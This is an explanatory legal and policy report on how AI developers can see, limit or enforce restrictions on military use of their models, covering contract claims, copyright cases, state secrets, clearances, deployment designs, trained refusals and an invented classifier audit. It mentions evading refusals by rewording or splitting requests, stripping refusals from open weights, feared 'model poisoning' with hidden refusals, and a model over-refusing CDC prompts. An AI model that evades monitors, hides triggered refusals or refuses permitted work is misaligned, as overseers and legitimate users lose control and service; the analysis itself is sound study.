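Besides claiming money, a company can use the Disputes Act process to ask for a ruling on what a contract term means. For example, a developer could ask whether searching purchased phone-location records counts as "mass surveillance", and a judge might be able to answer without hearing any secret facts. The court would want a real disagreement rather than a hypothetical one. The ruling wouldn't show whether anyone had broken the term, but government lawyers would find it hard to ignore. This may be the most useful claim available to a developer that cares more about the limit than about compensation.

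The government can also terminate a contract for convenience, which means ending it because that suits the government, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. Under a commercial contract, it then pays for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs the termination caused, but not for the profit the vendor expected to make on the rest. Courts will intervene if an official acted in bad faith or clearly abused the power, but vendors rarely prove either. A developer that complains about a breach therefore risks losing the contract and receiving little compensation.

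### What software vendors have recovered

A company can't use copyright law to get an injunction, a court order to stop, against the federal government, though it often can against a private customer that goes beyond its licence. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), its only remedy for government infringement is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same law covers contractors who infringe on the government's behalf with its authorization or consent, so the company can't get an injunction by suing the prime contractor or the cloud host instead.

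The leading example is the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). Bitmanagement, a small German company, made software for viewing three-dimensional graphics, which the US Navy bought through a reseller and used to show its bases and other facilities. Under a later arrangement, the Navy could install the software on any number of computers, provided that a tracking program called Flexera limited how many people used the software at once.

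From 2013 the Navy made Bitmanagement's software available on more than 429,000 computers. Flexera was supposed to limit the number of users but didn't. It never monitored one of the software's two versions, and the Navy switched off Flexera's monitoring of the other in 2015, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2022).

Bitmanagement sued in 2016. It initially sought about $600 million (Thubron, *US Navy pays German company $154,400 after losing piracy lawsuit*). By its final appeal, it was seeking $85,913,400, or $200 per copy. The courts awarded $154,400, less than 0.2 percent of that. The case took more than eight years and two rounds of appeals (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*).

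The award was so small because the courts based it on the licence the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated just before the infringement began. The trial judge decided that the Navy would have paid for the people who used the software, not for every copy. That came to 597 individual licences at $200 each and 100 shared ones at $350 each. The Navy had no usage logs for the first of the three years, so the judge used the highest number from the other two.

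This method suits a vendor that wanted to sell more licences. It makes much less sense for a developer that refused to allow a use at any price, because the court has to imagine a sale the developer would never have made.

A newer case, the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), went somewhat better for the vendor. The software was a tool for linking military and veterans' health records, and its licence allowed a single backup copy. It could detect unauthorized copying, but turning that feature on would have created security risks on the government's networks, so the government agreed to monitor itself. Its lead contractor then made thousands of unauthorized copies. While the vendor and the government were negotiating payment for the extra copies, a government official ordered every copy at a test centre deleted.

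4DD asked for more than $5 billion. The trial court penalized the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence and awarded 4DD roughly $12.7 million in damages. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved basing damages on a hypothetical negotiation between the two sides, but it sent part of the award back because the trial judge had wrongly assumed they would have known the government would later abandon the software. In *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects that this correction could raise the award considerably. But the appeals court also ruled that a vendor can't collect extra damages from the government for deliberate infringement.

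Both vendors complained of too many copies or users, which copyright law handles fairly well. A ban on surveillance instead restricts the purpose of a use, and breaking it may not infringe copyright. In an earlier appeal in the Bitmanagement case, the Federal Circuit treated the tracking requirement as a condition of the licence, so the Navy's copying was an infringement because the Navy ignored that requirement. If the requirement had been only a promise, Bitmanagement would have had just a contract claim.

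Calling a ban on surveillance a "condition" might not be enough either. In 2010 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that World of Warcraft players who used bots broke the game's terms but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying. The government could argue that a ban on surveillance has nothing to do with copying either. It could also argue that copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because no human wrote them. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

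### When the evidence is secret

None of the disputed facts in those two cases had to stay secret. In a dispute over use on a classified network, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides, sometimes without seeing the evidence, whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would expose military secrets.

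A lawsuit can go ahead even if it involves classified information. Courts can hold closed hearings, and lawyers with clearances can read classified documents if the government agrees. But if the judge upholds the state secrets privilege, neither side can use the evidence it covers, however important that evidence is.

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows how military secrecy can limit what courts can examine in a contract dispute. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft. The work fell behind schedule and went over budget. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract, blamed the companies and demanded back about $1.35 billion. The companies said the delays were partly the government's fault because it had not shared its knowledge of stealth technology. Courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets.

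The Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but did not get the further $1.2 billion they wanted. No court decided who was to blame, and the parties settled in 2014.

The ruling was narrow. It dealt with a contractor that had a plausible defence to the government's claim that it had broken the contract, and secrecy cost the government money too. A developer suing over a forbidden use would be in a weaker position because it would be the one making the accusation, and it would normally lose if the privilege removed its evidence. If the court left both sides where they were before the suit, the military could keep using the model.

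### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkspur makes a language model, and a prime contractor called Corran runs it on a secret military network. Larkspur's licence forbids using the model to search bulk commercial data about Americans. Corran has accepted the licence, and the military has agreed in its contract with Corran to follow it. Larkspur has no right to see prompts or logs.

A newspaper reports that a military command has been using a language model to search location data bought from brokers, but it doesn't name the model. Larkspur can tell from its latest payment from Corran that use has tripled in two months. Larkspur has grounds for suspicion, but several other companies' models run on the same network, and a new group of analysts doing permitted work could explain the increase.

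Larkspur asks Corran what happened, and Corran answers that the work is classified and it can't discuss it. Even asking can hurt a company, as Anthropic found after the Maduro raid, when Michael's memorandum later counted questioning of this kind against it. If a Larkspur engineer with a clearance saw something on the network while fixing a fault, the engineer can't lawfully tell Larkspur's lawyers unless the lawyers are also cleared and the government agrees that they need to know.

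Larkspur wants to make a formal claim, but it has no contract with the military, so it needs Corran's help. Suppose Corran agrees. Corran must state the amount claimed and certify the supporting data, which consist of a newspaper article and a payment statement. The contracting officer rejects the claim, and Corran sues on Larkspur's behalf in the Court of Federal Claims.

The complaint has to contain enough facts to make a breach plausible. The government says the article could be about any model, and a judge might well dismiss the case at this point. If the judge lets it continue, Corran's lawyers ask for the logs. The department could let cleared lawyers see them in a closed process. It could also claim the state secrets privilege, arguing that disclosing the logs would reveal whom the military watches and how. If the judge agrees, Corran can't use its best evidence, and the case probably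 fails.

Even if the logs proved that 60 analysts ran forbidden searches, the judge might award Larkspur what a licence for those searches would have cost. At $2,000 per analyst, that would be $120,000, probably less than Larkspur's lawyers would have charged to read the logs. The judge could not order the searches to stop. By then, the department might have ended Corran's contract for convenience and moved the work to another company's model.

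Larkspur would have done better to negotiate different terms at the start. A right to a regular summary of use would have given it more evidence than a newspaper article. A right to withhold new versions of the model after an unresolved complaint would have given it some leverage without going to court. The department would have had to agree to either term before anything went wrong.

### What a restriction achieves without a lawsuit

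A restriction that no court will enforce can still affect what the military does. Government lawyers review contracts and operations, and a written ban gives them a reason to say no or to insist that the department change the contract first. Michael's memorandum contains a small sign of this. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that he called "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service", so somebody had apparently compared the operation with the terms, though perhaps only after the argument had started.

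The prime contractor also has some reason to take the terms seriously. It has agreed to them, its cleared staff may work alongside the people using the model, and suing it is easier for the developer than suing the government. It also needs the developer for the next version of the model. But it usually earns far more from the military than it would lose by upsetting one supplier, especially now that several companies offer models on classified networks.

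The developer can also stop supplying the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. Withdrawing doesn't undo past misuse, but the developer would no longer be supplying better models for future misuse.

If officials publicly accept a written ban on surveillance and a leak later shows they ignored it, they have to explain to Congress and the press why they broke their word, even if the surveillance was legal. Without the ban, they could simply say they had followed the law.

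The department's behaviour suggests that these effects are real. It spent three months arguing over two restrictions that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If officials had planned to ignore the restrictions, they could have signed without a dispute. Some objected in principle to a vendor setting any limits. But Michael's complaint that the terms went further than the law suggests that at least some officials meant to follow them.

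## Does a security clearance entitle a company to know how its model is used?

A clearance doesn't entitle a company to know how its model is used, though the company can't lawfully see anything classified without one. A clearance makes a company or a person eligible to receive classified information, but they receive a particular fact only if their work for the government requires it. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and still could not see what the military did with Claude.

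### From clearing a company to sharing a fact

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying information and giving people access to it. The regulation 32 CFR Part 117 applies those conditions to contractors. Information is classified as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage a leak could do.

A company can't apply for a facility clearance itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for government work that requires the access. Officials then check, among other things, that it is an American company with a record of lawful conduct and isn't under too much foreign control. Its senior manager, security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need personal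 clearances.

The government can end a company's facility clearance when it no longer needs classified information, even if the company has done nothing wrong. If a customer moves its classified work to another supplier, the company may therefore lose its clearance as well.

Each employee who will handle classified information also needs a personnel clearance, granted after a background investigation. The employee signs a non-disclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, promising never to reveal classified information to anyone without first confirming that the government has authorised that person to receive it. The company must report any refusal to sign, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*.

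A cleared employee who has signed must still have a need-to-know. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* describes this as a requirement that someone who lawfully holds the information judge that the recipient requires it for "tasks or services essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". The holder may be a military officer or another contractor's engineer, but either one has to apply the government's test. A developer's worry that a customer is misusing its model doesn't meet that test unless dealing with misuse is part of the developer's job.

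The contract largely defines the job. The government issues a security specification with each classified contract, and the Department of War uses a form called DD 254 for this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* requires the specification to identify "the specific elements of classified information involved in the contract". Officials may let the contractor advise on the form, but they make the final decision.

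A developer could gain some visibility into how its model is used through this form. If the contract required the developer to check for barred uses, and the form covered the prompt logs needed for those checks, the developer's cleared staff would have a good claim to see the logs. Their right to look would come from the contract, and their clearances would let them exercise it.

Some information has further restrictions. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and a company needs an additional eligibility check to receive it. Special access programmes protect especially sensitive projects, and the executive order limits access to a fairly small number of people. An engineer with a top secret clearance may not know that one of these programmes exists.

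The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires a cleared company's senior manager to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". This rule covers the company's own classified work and is meant to protect secrets, so it doesn't give the company a right to know what a customer does with its product. The same rules also provide for regular inspections, sometimes unannounced, but the government inspects the contractor.

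### Who decides on access

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine repair base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and his failure to disclose some of them, and then removed him from his job, which required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

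In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the Navy had judged Egan correctly when it denied him a security clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure. Justice Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that the responsible agency must have broad discretion over who sees classified information.

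A developer that sued to see military prompts would be asking a judge to overrule an agency on who may see its secrets. The government would cite Egan, although that case concerned an individual employee's clearance rather than a company's need-to-know.

Congress could still pass a law giving developers, or an outside inspector, access to records of use, because Blackmun wrote in Egan that courts hold back in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, objected that officials often cite the case for unchecked presidential power, when it began as a dispute over what Congress had meant in a statute. A president might challenge a law granting access as an intrusion on the powers of the commander in chief, and Egan doesn't settle who would win.

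### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's clearances gave them

Anthropic had a security clearance, although people often assume that AI companies lack one and therefore can't see classified uses. Anthropic's two bans were already in force when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of War, cleared the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department did not then treat the company's usage restrictions as a sign of security risk.

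A facility clearance requires cleared officials, so at least one person at Anthropic, and probably several, held a top secret clearance. But cloud providers and the department tested each new model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic only responded to the department's feedback and requests. Its staff had little reason to know about particular missions for that work.

A security clearance alone does not entitle a company to know about classified uses of its model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, a contractor may share classified information with a cleared subcontractor only when the subcontractor needs it for the contract. After the Maduro raid, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played. Both companies were doing classified work, but if Claude's part in the raid was classified, Anthropic's clearance alone would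 not have allowed Palantir to answer.

Whether the person asking had a need-to-know would have depended on the reason for the question. An engineer trying to find out why Claude had failed at a task might have had one, but an executive uneasy about the raid probably would not. The court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the question concerned Claude's performance, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else.

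OpenAI describes a closer role for its staff. It says cleared engineers will work alongside the government and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". It doesn't give their clearance levels or explain what "in the loop" means. The researchers might read prompts that a filter has flagged, or they might only help improve the filters.

Engineers who work with military users would probably see a good deal of real use, but mainly on the projects they were helping with. Even if an unpublished clause or the contract's security form assigns the researchers to check compliance with OpenAI's red lines, they couldn't describe a classified breach to uncleared colleagues. OpenAI's cleared staff could therefore know about a violation that most of its leadership didn't know about.

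### What a company can do without a clearance

A developer doesn't need a clearance to get its model onto a classified network. It can give the trained model, which is normally unclassified, to a cleared company that installs it on its own approved servers. The developer needs a clearance only if its part of the work involves access to classified information.

Fortune (2026) described a handful of infrastructure companies that let defence and intelligence agencies use commercial models securely. One is Ask Sage, a platform that thousands of Pentagon teams use. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, estimated that this market was "probably" worth $2 billion.

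An uncleared developer can still write use restrictions into its licence, train the model to refuse some requests before handing it over, and test it on invented prompts that resemble military work. It can also ask for unclassified reports, such as monthly usage totals or a statement from the host that it knows of no breach, provided the government agrees that the answers aren't secret. The host's cleared staff could check compliance for the developer, but they would need the government's permission and would be checking on a paying customer of their own employer.

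The developer can't send its own engineer to examine a classified failure, so its model may keep making a mistake that nobody is allowed to tell the developer about.

An uncleared executive has more freedom to discuss leaks. If a newspaper publishes leaked classified details of a misuse, a cleared contractor is still bound by a signed agreement to protect them until the government formally advises otherwise. An uncleared executive has not signed that agreement and can usually discuss the article in public.

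### Training models on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would happen in a secure data centre approved for classified government projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Models on classified networks could previously read secret documents but could not be trained on them, according to The Decoder.

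The department would train copies of the models and remain the sole owner of the data. Company staff could see classified data only in rare cases and only with a clearance, according to *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (The Daily Perspective, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The department planned to test the training first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

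This plan could leave developers knowing even less than they do now. Contractors must treat material that restates classified information in a new form as classified, and officials would very probably apply the same principle to a model trained on secret reports. The developer could then no longer take the version the military was using back to its laboratory to check whether the training had changed its behaviour, for example by weakening its refusals.

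The same plan raises a need-to-know problem inside the Pentagon. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that a model trained on intelligence from human sources might reveal an operative's name to a part of the department that isn't supposed to have it.

### When a cleared engineer sees a barred use

Larkspur, the invented developer from the previous section, forbids using its model to search bulk commercial data about Americans. Suppose Corran, the prime contractor, needs help with a fault on the secret network. The government agrees that Ruth Hollis, a Larkspur engineer with a secret clearance, needs to see the error logs. She finds dozens of prompts in the logs in which users asked the model to trace named Americans through location records bought from a broker.

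Hollis can most easily raise this with the people who already have access to the logs, such as the officials who run the system. If they ignore her, she could approach several other people.

**The chief executive.** Larkspur's chief executive has a clearance as the company's senior manager for security purposes. But Hollis may share only what the chief executive needs for the classified contract. If the contract makes Larkspur responsible for checking that users follow its licence, Hollis has a good argument for sharing what she saw. If it covers only supply and repairs, she should ask the government first. The chief executive would also have trouble acting on the information. Contractors must have a system to verify that they use classified information only for "a lawful and authorized" government purpose, and preparing for a commercial dispute may not count as one.

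Hollis can't tell the uncleared safety team anything classified, even in paraphrase, because *Safeguarding*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, protects such information "regardless of its form". She also can't hint that they should look into location data. She can tell them she fixed the fault and share any technical details that the government's guidance treats as unclassified. If a colleague keeps pressing her for more, Larkspur may have to report that colleague to the government for seeking unauthorised access.

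**The contracting officer** is a sensible choice for reporting a breach of contract. Under the defence procurement rules on *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, a contractor's employee may report wrongdoing to Pentagon employees who oversee contracts, among others. Hollis must use a secure channel and make sure the officer is cleared for the information. The officer can compare the prompts with the contract and ask the command to stop. But the officer works for the department that wrote the prompts, and may accept its lawyers' view that the searches are allowed.

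The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, is also on the list. The office's cleared investigators can obtain the logs themselves, so Hollis doesn't have to commit a serious offence by copying them. The inspector general is more independent than the contracting officer but may take less interest in a search that broke only a vendor's licence.

Members of Congress and committee representatives are also on the list, but the whistleblower rules give no right to disclose classified information "not otherwise provided by law", so Hollis can't email the prompts to a committee. Members don't need clearances, but their staff do. Without giving any classified detail, Hollis could tell the committee that she has a concern about a contract and needs a secure way to explain it.

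A 1998 law provides a more formal route if the people writing the prompts work for an intelligence agency. Contractors as well as employees can take a serious complaint to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) notes that the law itself contains no specific protection against reprisal, though later laws added some.

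Hollis's protection depends on what she reports. The main statute for defence contractors' employees protects them when they report violations of law, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste or serious dangers to public health or safety. If she reasonably believes that the searches are illegal, she is covered. If they are lawful and break only Larkspur's licence, she would have to argue that they amount to abuse of authority or gross mismanagement of a contract, and she might lose. Larkspur wrote its ban to stop some lawful uses, and she would have the least protection when reporting those.

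The statute also protects her mainly from her employer, and Larkspur has little reason to punish her. She is more at risk of losing her clearance or her access to the network. Other laws forbid officials from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure. But if they gave a different reason, it would be hard under Egan to get a court to examine it.

Suppose she goes to the inspector general, who confirms the searches and persuades the command to stop. The findings would probably be classified, and nobody would have to share them with Larkspur. Its executives might learn only that Hollis had fixed the fault.

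## What can a developer see or stop once the model is deployed?

What a developer can see or stop depends mostly on who runs the computers. A developer that runs its own service can read prompts and cut off a customer. One that hands its model over to someone else's classified cloud can usually do neither, and can then influence use only through how it trained the model and whether it supplies the next one.

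### Deployment designs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. When a user sends a prompt, the computer that holds the weights computes the answer. Whoever operates that computer can record the prompt, screen it or decline to answer it, and anyone else needs the operator's cooperation to do the same.

With an ordinary commercial service, the developer or a cloud partner runs the model, so the developer can screen requests, block an account or shut down the whole service. A shutdown can happen fast. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to the public, the US government forced them offline with a 90-minute ultimatum, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

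The military got access to Claude through a different design, in which the developer gives the model's weights to a cloud that the government or a contractor controls. The host installs the model and keeps the logs, so the developer learns only what the host or the customer chooses to report.

A developer can also run its own service inside a classified cloud, which is roughly what OpenAI describes. The developer's cleared staff work on the secure network and maintain the filters. Most of the company still can't see prompts or logs, because these can't leave the network without the government's permission.

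An air-gapped appliance is a set of servers that arrives with the model installed and has no connection to outside networks. Someone has to carry updates in, and the developer sees a log only if the customer carries one out. The developer could build in an expiry date, after which the model stops working until the customer gets a new key. Ordinary software vendors do this, but a military customer is unlikely to accept a model that might expire during a war.

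When a developer releases a model's weights openly, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can download them. The developer may not know that a military is using the model. The user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

| Design | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
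| Ordinary commercial service, for comparison | Prompts, outputs and logs, within its privacy terms | Filters at any time; the model, by swapping in a new one | A request, an account or the whole service |
| Weights in a government or contractor cloud (Claude Gov) | Only what the host or customer reports | Nothing in the delivered model; it can offer a replacement | Nothing it has delivered; it can withhold the next model |
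| Developer-run service in a classified cloud, with cleared staff (OpenAI, by its own account) | Prompts and logs, but only through cleared staff whose work requires them | Filters; the model, probably with the customer's approval | Requests, if the filters can block them; the service, if the contract allows it |
| Air-gapped appliance | Nothing, unless the customer hands over logs | Nothing until the customer installs an update | Nothing, unless it built in an expiry date |
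| Open weights | Nothing, perhaps not even who the user is | Nothing in copies that users already have | Nothing |

A developer may see less of a real system than its table row indicates. For example, if analysts use the model through a prime contractor's product, the developer may see the prompts the product generates but not what the analysts typed.

### What the court found about Claude Gov

The most detailed public account of a classified deployment is the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude Gov model once it had provided the model to the department or a prime contractor.

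Using a deployed model like Claude Gov doesn't change its weights, so the model can't get worse on its own. Anthropic has no way to put new data into a delivered model, although Michael's memorandum had warned that Claude would "drift", or degrade, as Anthropic did so. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software either, so it has to train a new one to replace it. Claude Gov's answers may still change if the customer gives it different instructions, documents or tools, but Anthropic doesn't control those.

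Anthropic can't view the department's prompts. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block the prompt or affect the answer. Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other lawsuit, adds that the company can't operate any classifiers (programs that sort prompts into categories such as harmless and suspicious) on the deployed system.

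The department and the cloud providers test a new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. If Anthropic trained a new refusal into a model, the department would have a chance to find it before relying on the model.

Most of these findings rest on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in showing that the company couldn't interfere. But the government offered no evidence against the declaration and relied on its description of the testing.

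The government's position also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government later told the court that Anthropic's real-time access to deployed models was not its "true concern".

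### Refusals built in before delivery

A developer can have a technical veto over a model it can no longer reach if, before handing the model over, it trains it to refuse certain requests. The developer can train the model on examples of refusals, or have it respond to many requests and reward it for declining the forbidden ones. Training stores the tendency to refuse in the weights, so the model keeps it wherever it is deployed, including on a network with no outside connection.

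These refusals mattered in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the second supply chain risk designation. The court noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said the principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". According to the court, built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

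In the best-documented case, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The California district court did not say what the prompts were about, but the CDC studies dangerous germs, and some of its ordinary questions could easily look like questions about biological weapons. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem.

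Refusals of this kind are imprecise because a model has little information beyond the text it receives. It usually can't confirm that the user works for a disease agency. If the developer trains it to refuse broadly enough to stop a weapon maker, it will also refuse some epidemiologists. A user with bad intentions may still get an answer by rewording the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

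Anthropic trained Claude Gov differently from the commercial model and says Claude Gov handles classified material that the commercial model may refuse to work with. Amodei told the department he knew of no military operation that the usage restrictions had obstructed.

It's less clear whether Claude Gov would refuse the two uses that Anthropic's contract terms barred. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic restricted these uses through both its contracts and safeguards built into its models, but the district court called the military usage policy purely contractual. The two accounts may be compatible. Anthropic may never have trained Claude Gov specifically to refuse surveillance of Americans, but the model's general training on privacy could still lead it to refuse some such requests.

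Michael objected to the values behind the model's training, complaining on television of a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution", according to BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*. He also recalled wondering "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight, according to Fortune (2026).

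Testing makes such a surprise less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody can try every prompt that might be used in a war. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect.

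A trained refusal is therefore a crude veto. After delivery, the developer can't lift it for a deserving case or extend it to a new kind of misuse. On a classified network, the developer may never find out that the model has refused anything.

### Withholding the next model

A delivered model doesn't improve, so the customer will eventually want a new one, which the developer can refuse to supply. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas spoke of the model "that everyone knows they will need three months from now", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the September opinion, he wrote that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny.

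If a developer discovers a misuse and withholds its next model, the old one keeps running and the customer can continue the misuse, including any operation already under way. The customer is worse off only over the following months, as its model falls behind newer ones.

How much the military loses when a developer withholds its model depends on what else it can buy. When Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that removing it would probably take at least three months. Citing Defense One, it said operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that the replacements worked as expected. Other suppliers have since taken over most of the classified work, so a developer that withholds a model today may just lose the sale.

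A company with a much better model would still have some leverage. In April, about a month after the designation, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The district court cited these reports as a sign that the government didn't really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. They also suggest that the government finds it hard to do without a leading model, even from a supplier it has tried to exclude.

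Delivering a new model is also the developer's only chance to add refusals. The government's lawyers in California warned of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might deliver a new version secretly trained to fail. The D.C. Circuit accepted a broader worry. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A later section covers the legal weight of that fear.

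If the developer tells the department what a model will refuse to do, the department can test for those refusals and reject the model if it objects to them. But testing might miss a hidden refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The California court found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would hide a refusal in this way.

A military customer can protect itself by keeping the old model until it trusts the new one. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends that militaries control when versions change, keep the ability to return to an earlier version, and build systems that can switch to another supplier's model. A military that followed this advice would remove most of the leverage a developer gets from withholding a model. The paper is conceptual and does not test its recommendations.

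### OpenAI's claim to verify its limits

OpenAI says it can do much more than Anthropic could. It says its cloud-only design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He also wrote that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about these issues was "just straight up lies". The California district court quoted both remarks.

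OpenAI published its account the next day, before Amodei's memorandum became public, and made nearly the opposite charge, that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified one, including Anthropic's. The court's findings on Claude Gov support OpenAI on this point. Anthropic had a written policy, a monitor it couldn't read and no way to intervene. If OpenAI's system works as described, OpenAI can see and stop more than Anthropic could.

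OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" compliance is overstated. Its cleared staff can read flagged prompts only if the government agrees that their work requires it, so OpenAI depends on the department for access to the evidence it needs to verify compliance.

A prompt may also lack the facts that determine whether a use is allowed. OpenAI's contract bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans. If an analyst asks the model to summarise where a phone has been over the past month, the prompt may not show whether the phone's owner is American, where the data came from or why the analyst wants to know. A classifier can flag the prompt for review, but someone would have to ask the analyst's unit for the missing facts.

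OpenAI is also too confident when it says its cloud-only deployment means that use in autonomous weapons "cannot happen". A model in a distant data centre could choose a target and send it to a weapon by radio. The D.C. Circuit described a use of Claude in which the model identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike. The model could do all of this remotely. Many weapon designers would avoid this arrangement because an enemy can jam the radio link, so OpenAI's restriction probably makes such weapons less likely.

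OpenAI hasn't said whether its classifiers can block a military request or only record it. Classifiers that can block requests would be the kind of technical veto that the White House told agencies in June to prevent. If they only record requests, OpenAI has the beginnings of an audit, and how well it works depends on how many flagged prompts people have to read.

### An invented audit

Suppose that users on a classified network send a model one million prompts, 10 of which break the contract. A classifier screens every prompt, catching 99% of the barred ones and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the permitted ones. These figures are invented, and the classifier's accuracy is generous given how alike barred and permitted prompts can look.

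- Barred prompts flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Permitted prompts flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000.
- Share of flagged prompts that are really barred: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 = about 1%.

The classifier is rarely wrong about any one prompt, but barred prompts are so uncommon that it wrongly flags a hundred permitted prompts for every barred one submitted. People have to review the flags, and each reviewer needs a security clearance and the government's agreement that the job requires access.

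At 10 minutes per flag, the review would take about 168 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for one person. One person could keep up if the million prompts cover a month or more. If the network handles a million prompts a day, the review needs 21 people working full time. AI agents could quickly increase the number of prompts, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task.

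A better classifier would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of permitted prompts, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and one flag in 11 would be correct. But the easiest way to cut false alarms is to flag only the most suspicious prompts, which makes the classifier miss more of the barred ones. A second classifier could recheck the flagged prompts, but it would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first.

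The department might offer the developer only the number of flags, which it could perhaps release as unclassified. The developer would expect about 1,010 flags if 10 in a million prompts were barred, and about 1,000 if none were. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 30, so the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

A large programme would be easier to notice. If 1,000 of the million prompts were barred, the total would rise to about 1,990. The totals alone could therefore give some warning of mass surveillance if the developer knew the normal rate of false alarms, but they would not reveal a few serious violations. The risk scores that Claude Gov already records might provide this warning if the department agreed to share monthly totals.

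### What a log leaves out

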